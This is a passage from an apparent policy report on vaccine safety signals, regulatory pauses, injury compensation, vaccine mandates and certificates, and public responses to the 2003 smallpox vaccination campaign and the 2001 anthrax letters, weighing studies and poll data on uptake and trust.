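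**mRNA vaccines and myocarditis, 2021.** Doctors already knew that smallpox vaccine could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. In spring 2021, Israeli and then American doctors saw it in young men who had recently had a second dose of an mRNA vaccine. The highest US rate was 106 reported cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine, among boys aged 16 and 17. That is very close to the rate of 1 in 10,000 in the worked example, but most patients recovered quickly.

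The CDC did not pause mRNA vaccination over myocarditis. In mid-2021 it estimated that a million second doses among males aged 12 to 29 would cause 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis and prevent 560 hospitalizations and 6 deaths over four months. British vaccine advisers judged that the benefits exceeded the risks by too little to justify vaccinating all healthy children aged 12 to 15 on health grounds alone, but the country's chief medical officers recommended one dose, partly to keep children in school. Sweden and Finland stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to young men. A large English study later supported that decision, finding 97 additional myocarditis cases per million men under 40 after a second Moderna dose, compared with 16 per million after infection. Averages over all ages had hidden that Pfizer's mRNA vaccine was clearly the better choice for these men.

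### Whether a pause protects trust or damages it

On March 15, 2021, Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine. Three days later, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it, usually with age limits. On April 13, US agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six clotting cases among 6.8 million doses, and the pause lasted ten days.

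People who defend the pauses argue that trust in vaccines depends on the belief that someone is monitoring their safety and will act on problems. They say that if regulators had let vaccination continue and the press had found the cases first, people would have trusted later assurances less. The US pause also had a medical purpose, because doctors needed to know that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. Critics reply that most people remember only that the government stopped the vaccine. They say the public sees resumption as pressure to finish the campaign, and that officials contradict themselves when they call a risk tiny after acting as though it were large.

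Polls from the time show heavy damage to confidence in the two vaccines. YouGov found in March 2021 that 55% of Germans considered AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe, up from 40% a few weeks earlier. In Britain, which had not paused its use, 77% considered it safe. In a KFF poll from the second half of April, 46% of US adults were confident that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for each of the mRNA vaccines. News of the clots could have caused some of this damage even without a pause, and Britons may have favored AstraZeneca's vaccine because it was developed at Oxford.

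There is much less evidence that the damage spread to vaccination in general. In the same KFF poll, 64% of adults had taken a vaccine or wanted one as soon as possible, up from 61% a month earlier. The European conjoint experiment began two weeks after the AstraZeneca suspensions, in three countries that had all suspended the vaccine. Respondents rated hypothetical British vaccines almost the same as American ones (5.33 and 5.35), and the technology behind a vaccine mattered little to them. Denmark dropped both vaccines linked to clots and still had about three-quarters of its population fully vaccinated by October.

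A simple comparison of US vaccinations before and after the Johnson & Johnson pause can't show whether the pause reduced them. Vaccinations peaked the week of the pause, and some commentators blamed it for the decline that followed. But the country was also about to run out of people eager to be vaccinated, as KFF predicted that same month.

The harm from pausing a vaccine depends mainly on whether people can get another one. If a million people wait ten extra days for a vaccine while 1 in 1,000 of them catches the disease each day, about 10,000 will be infected. If 0.5% of those die, the wait causes up to 50 deaths. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine would have given 3 or 4 of the million a dangerous clot. In the United States, most of those people could take an mRNA vaccine instead, so the pause did little harm. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had no alternative to the 1.7 million AstraZeneca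 doses it received in March 2021. It postponed its campaign when European countries suspended theirs, and later gave up about 1.3 million doses that it could not use before they expired.

A 100-day program may well have only one vaccine at first, which would put every country in the Congo's position. Stopping vaccination altogether would then be hard to justify unless the harm was common or the disease was mild. Restricting the vaccine to the groups with the most to gain, and explaining the decision plainly to the public, would keep most of the benefit. It would probably still reduce acceptance somewhat, since experiments on disclosing bad news suggest that candor protects trust but makes people less willing to be vaccinated.

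### Who pays when a vaccine injures someone

In 1976, insurers refused to cover the manufacturers of the swine flu vaccine, who would not supply it without insurance. Congress solved the problem by making the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit over the vaccine. Thousands of people filed claims. The United States has used some version of this arrangement ever since. Manufacturers are protected from lawsuits, and injured people can seek compensation from a public fund instead.

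There are now two such funds. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) in 1986 because lawmakers feared lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). It covers 16 mostly routine vaccines, and a tax of $0.75 per dose pays for the awards. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) covers products used in declared emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines through 2029. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) finds the CICP generally less comprehensive than the VICP. The claim totals come from *Data & Statistics* (2026) and *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), both published by HRSA, the HHS agency that helps run the VICP and decides CICP claims.

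| | Routine vaccines (VICP) | Emergency countermeasures (CICP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | The vaccine more likely than not caused the injury | "Compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" of direct causation |
| Deadline | Usually three years from the first symptom | Usually one year from receiving the product |
| What it covers | Medical costs, lost earnings, pain and suffering, death, lawyers' fees | Medical costs, part of lost earnings, death |
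| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Claims that succeeded | 13,310 of 26,670 decided | 149 of 8,004 decided |

Both programs can presume that a product caused an injury if the injury is on an official list and began within a set time. The routine program has such a list for its vaccines. The emergency program has lists for pandemic influenza and smallpox, but it had none for COVID-19 when people began to file claims. Those claimants therefore had to supply strong evidence that a new product had caused their injuries, when scientists were still studying that product.

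By June 2026, people had filed 14,152 COVID-19 claims with the emergency program. It had decided 7,407 of them, found 109 eligible (about 1.5%) and paid 60. Most of the rejected claims lacked medical records (2,944) or missed the deadline (2,633), so the low success rate does not mean that reviewers found them medically baseless. If we count only the eligible claims and those rejected for insufficient proof or severity, about 7% succeeded. That is still far below the routine program's rate, but the routine program handles better-understood injuries. About 60% of its awards also come from settlements in which HHS does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury.

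The emergency program was unprepared for the number of claims. It had four staff when the pandemic began, according to *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a December 2024 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A full decision took 24 months on average. By June 2024, the program had paid 14 people a total of about $419,000 for injuries from COVID-19 countermeasures, including myocarditis. On reconsideration, review panels upheld 389 of 392 refusals.

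The argument for more generous compensation starts from the liability shield, which stops people injured by an emergency vaccine from suing the manufacturer except for willful misconduct. People who take the vaccine accept a small unknown risk, partly for the benefit of others and often because the government asked. If the fund that replaces the lawsuit almost never pays, the few who are injured bear the losses from a program that protects everyone else. Their cases also lend credibility to anyone who says the authorities hide vaccine injuries.

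Generous compensation for vaccine injuries would cost little compared with the other costs of a pandemic. The routine program's awards average about $378,000. If a vaccine were given to 260 million Americans, as many as took a COVID-19 vaccine, and seriously injured 1 in 100,000 of them, paying each injured person that much would cost about $980 million, or less than $4 per vaccinated person. It is much less clear whether this would persuade anyone to get vaccinated, since few people know that the programs exist. Fairness is a stronger argument for generous compensation than higher uptake.

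Looser standards also carry a risk, because the public may take every award as proof that a vaccine causes the injury. HHS planned to propose a COVID-19 injury table in November 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. Richard Hughes, a health lawyer, saw the benefit of such a table but worried that Secretary Kennedy could list injuries without scientific support and then argue that courts cannot review the list. A table limited to well-established harms such as myocarditis would speed up payment to people with strong claims, but listing injuries the vaccines do not cause would give official backing to false beliefs.

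## Do mandates and restrictions work, and what do they cost in consent?

When governments required COVID-19 vaccination for entry to restaurants or for certain jobs, more people usually got vaccinated, especially where vaccination rates had been low. The rules had much less effect on people firmly opposed to vaccination. Surveys suggest that compulsion turns some willing people against a vaccine, but there is little good evidence that mandates reduced later vaccination. Whether a mandate is justified is a separate question, and the answer would be different for a far deadlier pathogen.

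### Degrees of coercion

A government can press people to accept a vaccine without injecting anyone by force. Usually, a person who refuses loses something.

| Measure | What a person who refuses loses | COVID-19 example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The reward | Cash payments in Greece |
| Entry certificate | Access to restaurants, events or travel, often unless they test negative or have recovered | France, Italy, Canadian provinces |
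| Job requirement | A job | US health workers |
| Fine | Money | All adults in Austria, people over 60 in Greece |

The order is only rough, since losing a job is worse for most people than paying a fine. Quarantines and lockdowns differ because they confine people who haven't refused anything.

Public health ethics and much quarantine law follow the principle of least restrictive means. If several measures would achieve the same aim, the authority should use the one that restricts freedom least. Before compelling anyone, it should have reason to think that easier access or payments would not be enough. The principle can also favor compulsion. *Attitudes on voluntary and mandatory vaccination against COVID-19*, a German survey study, argues that compulsory vaccination could be preferable if the realistic alternative is a prolonged lockdown.

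### What courts have allowed

The leading American case on mandates is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). In February 1902, the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated against smallpox in the past five years to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that liberty does not free a person from all restraint and that legislatures, not courts, should decide in the first instance how best to prevent smallpox. The Court approved a fine but not forced vaccination. It also warned that it could step in against "arbitrary and oppressive" uses of the power, and it did not read the law as applying to adults whom vaccination would seriously injure.

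The Court was less deferential during COVID-19. In November 2020, it blocked New York's limits of 10 or 25 people at religious services, partly because many shops faced no such limits. On January 13, 2022, it ruled on a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requirement that workers at companies with at least 100 employees get vaccinated or else take a weekly test and wear a mask. OSHA estimated that the requirement covered 84.2 million people, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Nat'l Fed. of Independent Business* (2022).

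The Court suspended the rule by six votes to three. It held that Congress had probably not given OSHA this power, because the agency regulates dangers at work and people can catch COVID-19 anywhere. On the same day, the Court allowed a vaccination requirement for staff at health facilities that receive Medicare and Medicaid money. Justia's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) explains that this rule fell within the health secretary's authority to protect patients, and that it allowed medical and religious exemptions.

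Both rulings were about which body may decide, and neither overturned *Jacobson*. So a state legislature could probably still require vaccination against a dangerous new pathogen, and Congress could give a federal agency clearer powers. European law also allows some compulsion. In April 2021, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Czech fines and preschool exclusions for families who refused routine childhood vaccines.

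Vaccines under an emergency use authorization are a harder case for mandates, because the FDA must ensure recipients know they can refuse. The US Justice Department concluded in July 2021 that this duty does not stop employers or public bodies from requiring such a vaccine.

### How much certificates raised uptake

Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer studied six countries that introduced COVID-19 certificates in 2021. They estimated how many doses people in each country would have taken without certificates, using a weighted mix of similar countries that had none. According to the University of Oxford's *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage* (2021), the increase in uptake began about 20 days before the rules took effect and lasted up to 40 days after. Israel gave about 243,000 extra doses per million people, France 128,000, Italy 66,000 and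 Switzerland 65,000. Germany, where uptake was already higher, and Denmark, where supply was limited, showed no significant increase.

This design removes trends that all the countries shared, but not other changes that happened in a country around the time it introduced certificates. Many governments introduced them because cases were rising, and the rise itself could have led people to get vaccinated. The model adjusted for case numbers but had no direct measure of fear.

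Canada allows a closer comparison because its provinces received vaccine from the same federal government but announced proof-of-vaccination rules on different dates, between August 5 and September 21, 2021. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* (Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung, 2023), a review, includes an estimate that weekly first doses rose about 66% in provinces that had announced a rule, relative to those that had not yet done so. First doses had followed similar trends in both groups before the announcements, which makes it more likely that the rules caused the difference.

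More than 80% of eligible Canadians already had a first dose by then, so this large jump added only 2.9 percentage points to coverage by the end of October, or about 979,000 people. Saskatchewan gained 5 points, about a quarter of its eligible people who were still unvaccinated. Some people may have gotten vaccinated anyway, only later. The estimates show little sign of this through October, but trends in a few provinces suggested that part of the gain would later disappear.

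*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* (Oliu-Barton et al., 2022) estimated how much certificates had raised uptake in three European countries by the end of 2021. The last column below shows the gain as a share of the people who would have stayed unvaccinated without certificates.

| | First-dose coverage at announcement | Coverage at end of 2021 | Estimated coverage without certificates | Gain | Share of remaining unvaccinated |
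|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 points | 37% |
| Italy | 61.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 points | 33% |
| Germany | 62.5% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 points | 19% |

A 13-point gain can matter a great deal near a threshold. In the earlier example with R = 3, the threshold was 74% coverage, and the gain took France from well below that to above it. The Delta variant spread faster than the virus in that example, so France still had outbreaks.

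Certificates tend to increase vaccination more where uptake is low, partly because more people are left to vaccinate. Early in a campaign, the unvaccinated also include many people who are busy, young or unworried, and losing access to nightclubs gives them a reason to book an appointment. Once most of them have been vaccinated, firm opponents make up more of the remainder. Mills and Rüttenauer found the largest increases in vaccination among people under 30.

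Starting coverage is only part of the explanation. Germany and Italy had almost the same first-dose coverage when they announced certificates, yet Italy's gain was over 50% larger than Germany's. Italy extended its certificate to workplaces in October. Germany did so in late November, and the effect there became statistically clear only then. This delay probably also explains why Mills and Rüttenauer, who stopped counting 40 days after the first rules, found no significant effect in Germany.

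### Jobs, cities, fines and payments

Job requirements also worked, within limits. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* found that US state mandates in mid-2021 raised the vaccinated share of health workers by about 3 to 6 percentage points within four weeks of being announced. The share had started between 84% and 88%. Many of the unvaccinated workers got vaccinated, though all of them had already had access to the vaccine for months and had seen what COVID-19 does to patients.

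City vaccine mandates for indoor venues had less clear effects. In *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes*, Melo, Neilson and Kemboi compared each of nine US cities with a weighted mix of similar metropolitan areas. Pharmacy Times reports that they found no consistent increase in first doses or fall in cases or deaths. Neilson points out that most of these cities already had high vaccination rates. People could also avoid the rules by eating in a nearby suburb, whereas a French resident would have had to leave the country.

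Austria went furthest in Europe by making vaccination compulsory for all adults in February 2022, with fines of up to €3,600. The government suspended the law in March, six days before the police were due to start enforcing it. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* found that daily doses in Austria kept falling after the mandate. By then, most willing Austrians had been vaccinated and the milder Omicron variant was spreading. Nobody had to pay a fine, so the episode is evidence only about the effect of threatening one.

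Payments are less coercive than mandates but also less reliable. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung cite a Swedish experiment in which a guaranteed payment raised first-dose uptake by 4.7%, and a US experiment in which payments had no significant effect. Both experiments were randomized, so they are better evidence of cause than most studies of mandates, which governments do not assign at random. Lotteries for vaccinated people had mixed results in the US.

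### Resistance before a mandate exists

Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom. Under a mandate, a person who was leaning toward vaccination may refuse in order to show that the choice is still theirs. Compulsion can also crowd out better motives. Someone who wanted to protect their neighbors may feel less public-spirited when acting under orders. And some people may infer that a vaccine is poor if the government has to force it on them.

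These effects can occur without an actual mandate. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, surveyed the same 2,018 Germans three times between April 2020 and May 2021. They asked how far people would agree with being vaccinated if the government only recommended vaccination, and if the government made it compulsory. Only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination all three times, compared with 16.5% for compulsory vaccination. Three-quarters of that 16.5% had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey, so their main objection was often to compulsion rather than the vaccine.

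In Germany, opposition to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination rose from 29.3% in the spring of 2020 to 42.6% in the autumn. No vaccine was available yet, and the government was promising that vaccination would stay voluntary. By May 2021, opposition had fallen to 31.6%. Schmelz and Bowles estimate that a mandate that summer, after the willing had been vaccinated, would have had little net effect on attitudes, with about half of the undecided staying undecided and the rest splitting almost evenly for and against.

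The survey deliberately asked about agreement instead of compliance. People can resent an order and still obey it, so the survey shows a loss of consent that may or may not reduce uptake. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021) presents a model in which people become more willing to get vaccinated as they see others do so. This favors starting with volunteers and compelling people later, if at all. In a fast epidemic, however, a government might be able to wait only a few weeks.

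A British survey found a similar reaction to certificates. In *The potential impact of vaccine passports on inclination to accept COVID-19 vaccinations*, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) report that the prospect of vaccine passports made undecided people less inclined, on balance, to get vaccinated, though they say they cannot tell whether the change was enough to make anyone refuse. In France, by contrast, Mills and Rüttenauer estimate that more than two-fifths of the extra doses came before the certificate rule took effect, so the prospect of the rule evidently hurried more people than it put off.

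*How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung and colleagues, 2026) compared counties on either side of US state borders before and after 21 state bans on proof-of-vaccination rules in 2021. Surprisingly, after governors banned the rules by executive order, weekly first doses rose about 38% to 44% more than in the comparison counties over the next eight weeks. The rise was concentrated in areas with more Trump voters and more vaccine hesitancy. Brosi and colleagues conclude that people who no longer feared a mandate felt free to choose the vaccine.

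That is possible, but the evidence is fragile. Bans passed by legislatures had no significant effect, and neither did all 21 bans taken together. Timing is also a problem, because Texas and Florida issued their orders within about a week of opening vaccination to all adults. Comparing neighboring counties removes this problem only if the neighboring states opened vaccination at the same time.

Fear of restrictions can also defeat a quarantine. On March 7, 2020, the Italian press published a draft decree to close off Lombardy, and some people rushed to catch trains out of Milan that night. In an outbreak of a deadlier disease, people who expect confinement would have even more reason to leave early or avoid a test.

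### Did mandates reduce later vaccination?

Rains and Richards made the best-known case that vaccine mandates reduce uptake of later vaccines. They compared 19 US states that had COVID-19 vaccine mandates, mostly for groups such as state employees, with 22 that had banned them. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say* reports that vaccination rates did not change significantly in the two months after mandates took effect. It also reports that mandate states later had lower uptake of COVID-19 boosters and flu vaccines than states with bans, after adjustment for uptake of the original COVID-19 vaccine.

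The study behind the first result could not detect small effects, so it does not show that the mandates failed. If a mandate covers 10% of a state's adults and raises their uptake by 5 percentage points, coverage among all adults rises by only half a point. That increase would be too small to see in statewide figures, even though the mandate had worked on the people it covered.

The second result depends on the adjustment. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, argues that researchers should not adjust for something the policy may have changed. Suppose two states both reach 70% vaccination coverage, one because 70% of residents were willing and the other because 65% were willing and a mandate added 5 percentage points. The adjustment treats the two states as alike. But the second has more reluctant residents, so fewer people there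 will take a voluntary flu vaccine, even if the mandate did no damage.

When Fitzgerald removed the adjustment, the result reversed, and mandate states had higher uptake of boosters and of flu vaccines for both adults and children. Rains and Richards could reply that they found no effect of mandates on the original vaccination rate, in which case the adjustment would do no harm. Fitzgerald answers that failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none.

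Fitzgerald does not claim that mandates raised later uptake either. States chose their own policies, and Bollyky and colleagues found that states that voted Democratic in 2020 generally used more mandates and kept them longer. Flu vaccination was also becoming more partisan. Becker's Hospital Review's *Pandemic-era flu shot rates mirror COVID-19 vaccine polarization* reports that researchers in Los Angeles saw the divide over the COVID-19 vaccine spread to the flu vaccine. Comparing mandate states with ban states therefore largely means comparing Democratic states with Republican ones, which cannot isolate the effect of the mandates.

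Bardosh, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2022) make a broader case against mandates in *The unintended consequences of COVID-19 vaccine policy*. They accept that the rules raised vaccination rates but note that the gains were largest among people under 30, who were at little risk from the virus. Protection against infection faded within months, which weakened the argument that vaccination protects others. Many rules ignored immunity from past infection, and politicians publicly insulted the unvaccinated. Bardosh and colleagues argue that all this entrenched distrust and widened inequality, and that it will reduce future cooperation.

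Bardosh and colleagues make strong criticisms of how governments designed and defended the rules, but the damage they predict is less certain. They present it as a set of hypotheses, yet their summary states that the policies "have had damaging effects" on trust. Much of their support comes from surveys and hypothetical choices, which often overstate resistance. For example, they cite an October 2021 survey in which 37% of unvaccinated people said they would quit if their employer required vaccination or weekly tests. In a KFF poll that month, 5% of unvaccinated adults had left a job over a requirement, although many deadlines had not yet arrived. They also say the Court found the OSHA rule unconstitutional, when it had ruled on the agency's powers.

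Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung, by contrast, found little evidence that mandates, certificates or payments reduced COVID-19 vaccination in whole populations, though these policies did little to raise vaccination among strongly hesitant people. Their review mostly covers uptake of the vaccine that each policy promoted, over weeks or months, so it cannot rule out the slower loss of cooperation that worries Bardosh and colleagues. No study yet measures that loss well.

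### Laws that limit health powers

The political backlash against mandates and restrictions is clearest in American law. In March 2021, Ohio's legislature overrode the governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. In May, Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. That month, Montana barred employers from treating workers differently because of their vaccination status, with some exceptions for health care. Montana's law covers vaccines in general, so it would also apply to a vaccine against a future threat.

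CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* describes research that counted 3,574 vaccine bills across all 50 states between 2019 and 2023. Lawmakers introduced 386 in 2019 and 1,154 in 2021. Of the total, 1,513 would have weakened requirements, funding or access, and 138 of those became law. States also adopted 377 laws that promote vaccination. These totals give little indication of how strong each law is, and a single ban on requirements can matter more than several small grants to clinics.

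Many of these restrictions came before the vaccine mandates. Governors and legislatures began banning proof-of-vaccination rules in March 2021, while most state mandates date from late July onward and the OSHA rule from November. Closures, mask orders and limits on worship are more likely causes of the early laws on emergency powers than vaccine mandates are. Politicians adopted the early bans on vaccine requirements mostly because they expected mandates.

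Later mandates may have added to the backlash, but party politics also played a large part. Republicans sponsored 86% of the bills to weaken vaccination policy, and the partisan difference remained after the researchers accounted for which party controlled each state. Some of these bills would probably have appeared without any COVID-19 vaccine mandate. Even so, health officials in several states now have less power than in 2019 to order closures or require vaccination, regardless of the pathogen.

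### Effective is not the same as justified

A mandate is effective if it leads to less harm than there would have been without it. To be justified, it must also prevent enough harm to outweigh the freedom it takes away, and no gentler measure should work nearly as well. Threatening people with prison might get more of them vaccinated against a mild cold without being justified. A mandate against a deadly disease might be well justified and still fail because the police will not enforce it.

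The French certificate illustrates how much a mandate's benefit depends on the severity of the disease. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review, cites an estimate that the certificate prevented 3,979 deaths in 2021. The estimated 13-percentage-point gain in vaccination is about 8.7 million people, so the policy prevented roughly one death for every 2,200 people it got vaccinated. If the disease had killed 20 times as many of the people it infected, and nothing else had changed, the figure would have been one for every 110. People who considered the certificate excessive in 2021 could consistently support it in the deadlier case.

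The justification for a mandate also depends on who benefits. *The Effect of Vaccine Mandates on Disease Spread* estimates that vaccine mandates at US colleges prevented 5.4 deaths per 100,000 residents of the surrounding counties over 13 weeks in autumn 2021. Few students die of COVID-19, so most of the people saved were probably their older neighbors. The state has a much weaker reason to require a vaccine that protects only the recipient, although other patients would still be harmed if unvaccinated people overcrowded hospitals.

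Some mandates would be unreasonable even against a deadlier pathogen. While willing people are still waiting for doses, a general vaccine mandate would achieve nothing, although requiring nurses to be vaccinated could still protect patients. A mandate for a vaccine developed in 100 days would also impose risks that nobody could yet measure, which strengthens the case for compensating anyone the vaccine injures. The US emergency compensation program is a poor basis for a mandate because it has rejected nearly all the COVID-19 claims it has decided.

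People can accept a mandate as legitimate, in the sense used here, without liking it. *Mandatory vaccination* reports that when France extended its childhood vaccine requirements in 2018, more than two-thirds of people surveyed agreed with the change, though about 57% considered the law authoritarian. Such legitimacy may be easier to win for familiar vaccines than for a new one.

*Vaccine Passports and Political Legitimacy* suggests that a government seeking such acceptance on incomplete evidence should state the rule's aims, show that they rest on values most citizens share, and treat the rule as provisional while researchers collect better evidence. For a 100-day vaccine, a legislature could limit the first requirement to people whose work endangers others, allow testing as an alternative where tests are good enough, and end the rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

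## Do people respond differently to a deliberate attack?

Most of the evidence on vaccine refusal comes from COVID-19, which killed fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it infected. That evidence may be a poor guide to an attack with a much deadlier pathogen, because frightened people might take anything that could protect them. In past emergencies, people did accept vaccines and drugs more readily when they thought they were in danger themselves. But many people whom officials considered at high risk did not believe they were, and others stopped treatment after a few weeks. Fear also did little to increase trust in the officials in charge.

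### Smallpox vaccination in 1947 and 2003

In March 1947, a man who had recently been in Mexico took a bus to New York, fell ill and died of smallpox. More cases followed. On April 4, the city's health commissioner, Israel Weinstein, urged everyone who had not been vaccinated since childhood to get vaccinated again. Of the city's 7.8 million residents, 6.35 million had done so by May 2, according to *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004).

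That figure may be too high. *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited* (Sepkowitz, 2004) adds up the daily numbers in The New York Times and gets about 2.5 million vaccinations. On one day, the official total rose by 950,000 although the city reported only 200,000 new vaccinations. Even 2.5 million would mean that about a third of the city was vaccinated in a month, and demand at times exceeded supply. When the vaccine ran out on April 16, police had to disperse a crowd of several hundred people who still wanted it.

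The timing suggests that fear drove the demand. In the first week, when the Times covered the outbreak in short items on page 21, about 600,000 people got vaccinated. A second death put the story on the front page on April 13, and within days the city was vaccinating at least 500,000 people a day. By then the danger had largely passed. On April 15, investigators reported that all the cases were linked and that tracing and vaccinating contacts had probably stopped the outbreak.

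In December 2002, after the terrorist attacks of the previous year, President George W. Bush announced another smallpox campaign. This time there was no outbreak, and smallpox had not occurred anywhere for more than two decades. The plan was to vaccinate 500,000 health workers, then up to 10 million emergency workers, and finally any members of the public who insisted. By April 2003, 29,584 civilians had taken the vaccine, about 6% of the first target. The total reached 38,004 in July 2003 and rose by only 1,575 over the next year, according to *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*. The military, which could order its members to take the vaccine, had vaccinated 365,000 people by April 2003.

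In *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the Institute of Medicine, which advised the CDC on the program, examined why it stalled. Surveys in 2002 had found most health workers willing to take the vaccine if their employer or state chose them for a response team. But the government never told them why it had singled out smallpox, why vaccination was urgent or why so many people needed it. Its advisers had first recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. They later raised this to 500,000, or roughly 100 people at each of 5,100 hospitals, but never recommended the planned 10 million. Several months into the campaign, state health officials were still asking for the reasoning. The final chapter, "Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program", finds that someone, presumably at the top of the executive branch, had severely limited what the CDC could say.

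Health workers had to weigh the vaccine's known risks against a benefit that nobody would describe, while the president repeated that he had no information about an imminent attack. One university health system decided to vaccinate only if a smallpox case appeared anywhere in the world, the government reported a serious risk, or somebody found the virus outside its two approved repositories. This reasonable policy would have let vaccination begin as soon as the threat became real.

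The vaccine's risks were larger than expected. Among service members vaccinated for the first time, doctors diagnosed inflammation of the heart or its lining in 16.1 per 100,000, compared with an expected 2.16. Engler, Nelson and colleagues followed 1,081 recipients closely in *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis* (2015) and found five cases, or about 1 in 200. Five cases give only a rough rate, but it suggests that routine reporting had missed most cases. Three vaccinated people had also died of heart attacks by late March 2003, possibly by coincidence. The campaign was already far behind its target, and Congress did not pass a compensation plan until April.

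New Yorkers in 1947 heard much less about side effects than people offered the vaccine in 2003. Weinstein told people with sore arms to use an icebag. Thorpe and colleagues found no increase in the city's heart deaths after the campaign, but their method could have missed a small increase and could not detect nonfatal heart inflammation. The two campaigns therefore differed in more than the threat. The people who declined in 2003 were also unusual. A law professor quoted in Medical Ethics Advisor's *Bioterrorism program may harm public trust* pointed out that the doubters this time were the medical establishment, which usually blames mistrust of vaccines on misinformation.

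### The anthrax letters of 2001

The anthrax attacks of fall 2001 are a better test of the objection, because the threat was real and people were dying of it. Someone mailed spores to news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Officials advised about 10,000 people who might have inhaled spores to take free antibiotics for at least 60 days. Spores can stay dormant in the lungs for weeks, and antibiotics kill only the bacteria that grow from them, so someone who stopped early could still fall ill.

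Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues (2002), in *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax*, interviewed 6,178 of these people. Of those interviewed, 97% had obtained the pills and 86% had taken at least one, but only 44% took them for the full 60 days.

Among those who started but stopped early, 43% gave side effects as their main reason, 25% thought their risk of anthrax was low, and 7% feared long-term harm. Over half of the people who took the pills reported symptoms such as nausea or diarrhea, though serious reactions were rare. *Adherence to Antimicrobial Inhalational Anthrax Prophylaxis among Postal Workers* (Jefferds, Laserson and colleagues, 2002) reports on workers at the Brentwood mail center in Washington, who could give more than one reason for stopping. Most gave at least five. Side effects were again the most common reason (78%), followed by fear of long-term effects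 (63%) and a belief that their risk of anthrax was low (51%). About a quarter were saving the pills for later. Distrust of officials does not appear on either list, but someone who distrusts an agency may be quicker to believe that its pills are harmful.

People were more likely to finish their antibiotics where the danger was more obvious. At Brentwood, where four workers developed inhaled anthrax and two of them died, 64% completed the course. At the Morgan mail center in New York, where no worker fell ill, 21% did. Jefferds and colleagues also found that Brentwood workers who thought they had probably inhaled spores were much less likely to stop early. But public health staff visited the Brentwood workers repeatedly, which may account for some of the difference between the two sites.

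A Connecticut survey shows how easily people can decide they are not in danger. In *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001*, Williams, Noviello and colleagues (2002) questioned 100 workers at a mail center that served the area where a woman had died of anthrax. Ninety-four had collected antibiotics, 68 had started them, and only 47 were still taking them less than three weeks later. The first tests of the building had found no anthrax, and officials had tried to reassure the workers, but later tests found spores in the sorting machines.

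Meanwhile, the news media reported rising demand for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, although officials were warning people not to keep their own supplies, according to *Patients' request for and emergency physicians' prescription of antimicrobial prophylaxis for anthrax*. Fear of an attack can evidently lead people who don't need a drug to seek it, while many who do need it stop taking it.

### Postal workers and Senate staff

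Brentwood's workers had good reason to feel that the authorities valued them less than Senate staff. An aide opened one of the letters in the Hart Senate Office Building on October 15, and the whole building had closed by October 17. Brentwood, which had sorted the same letter, stayed open until October 21. *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* explains that officials had relied on what they saw in Florida and New York, where contaminated mail had not made postal workers ill. Most of the Brentwood workers were Black, and *A Bitter Pill to Swallow* (Stein, Tanielian and colleagues, 2004) quotes one as saying, "We felt like the big house was more important than the field hands." Many also never received their nasal swab results, and some concluded that the results must have been positive.

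Senate staff also lost trust in public health agencies, but for a different reason. In the focus groups reported in *In Their Own Words* (Blanchard, Haywood and colleagues, 2005), they complained of inconsistent and disorganized messages, while Brentwood postal workers complained of unfair treatment by race and class. Many Senate staff trusted the Capitol physician's office to look after their interests. The postal workers had no equivalent and relied on coworkers and the news.

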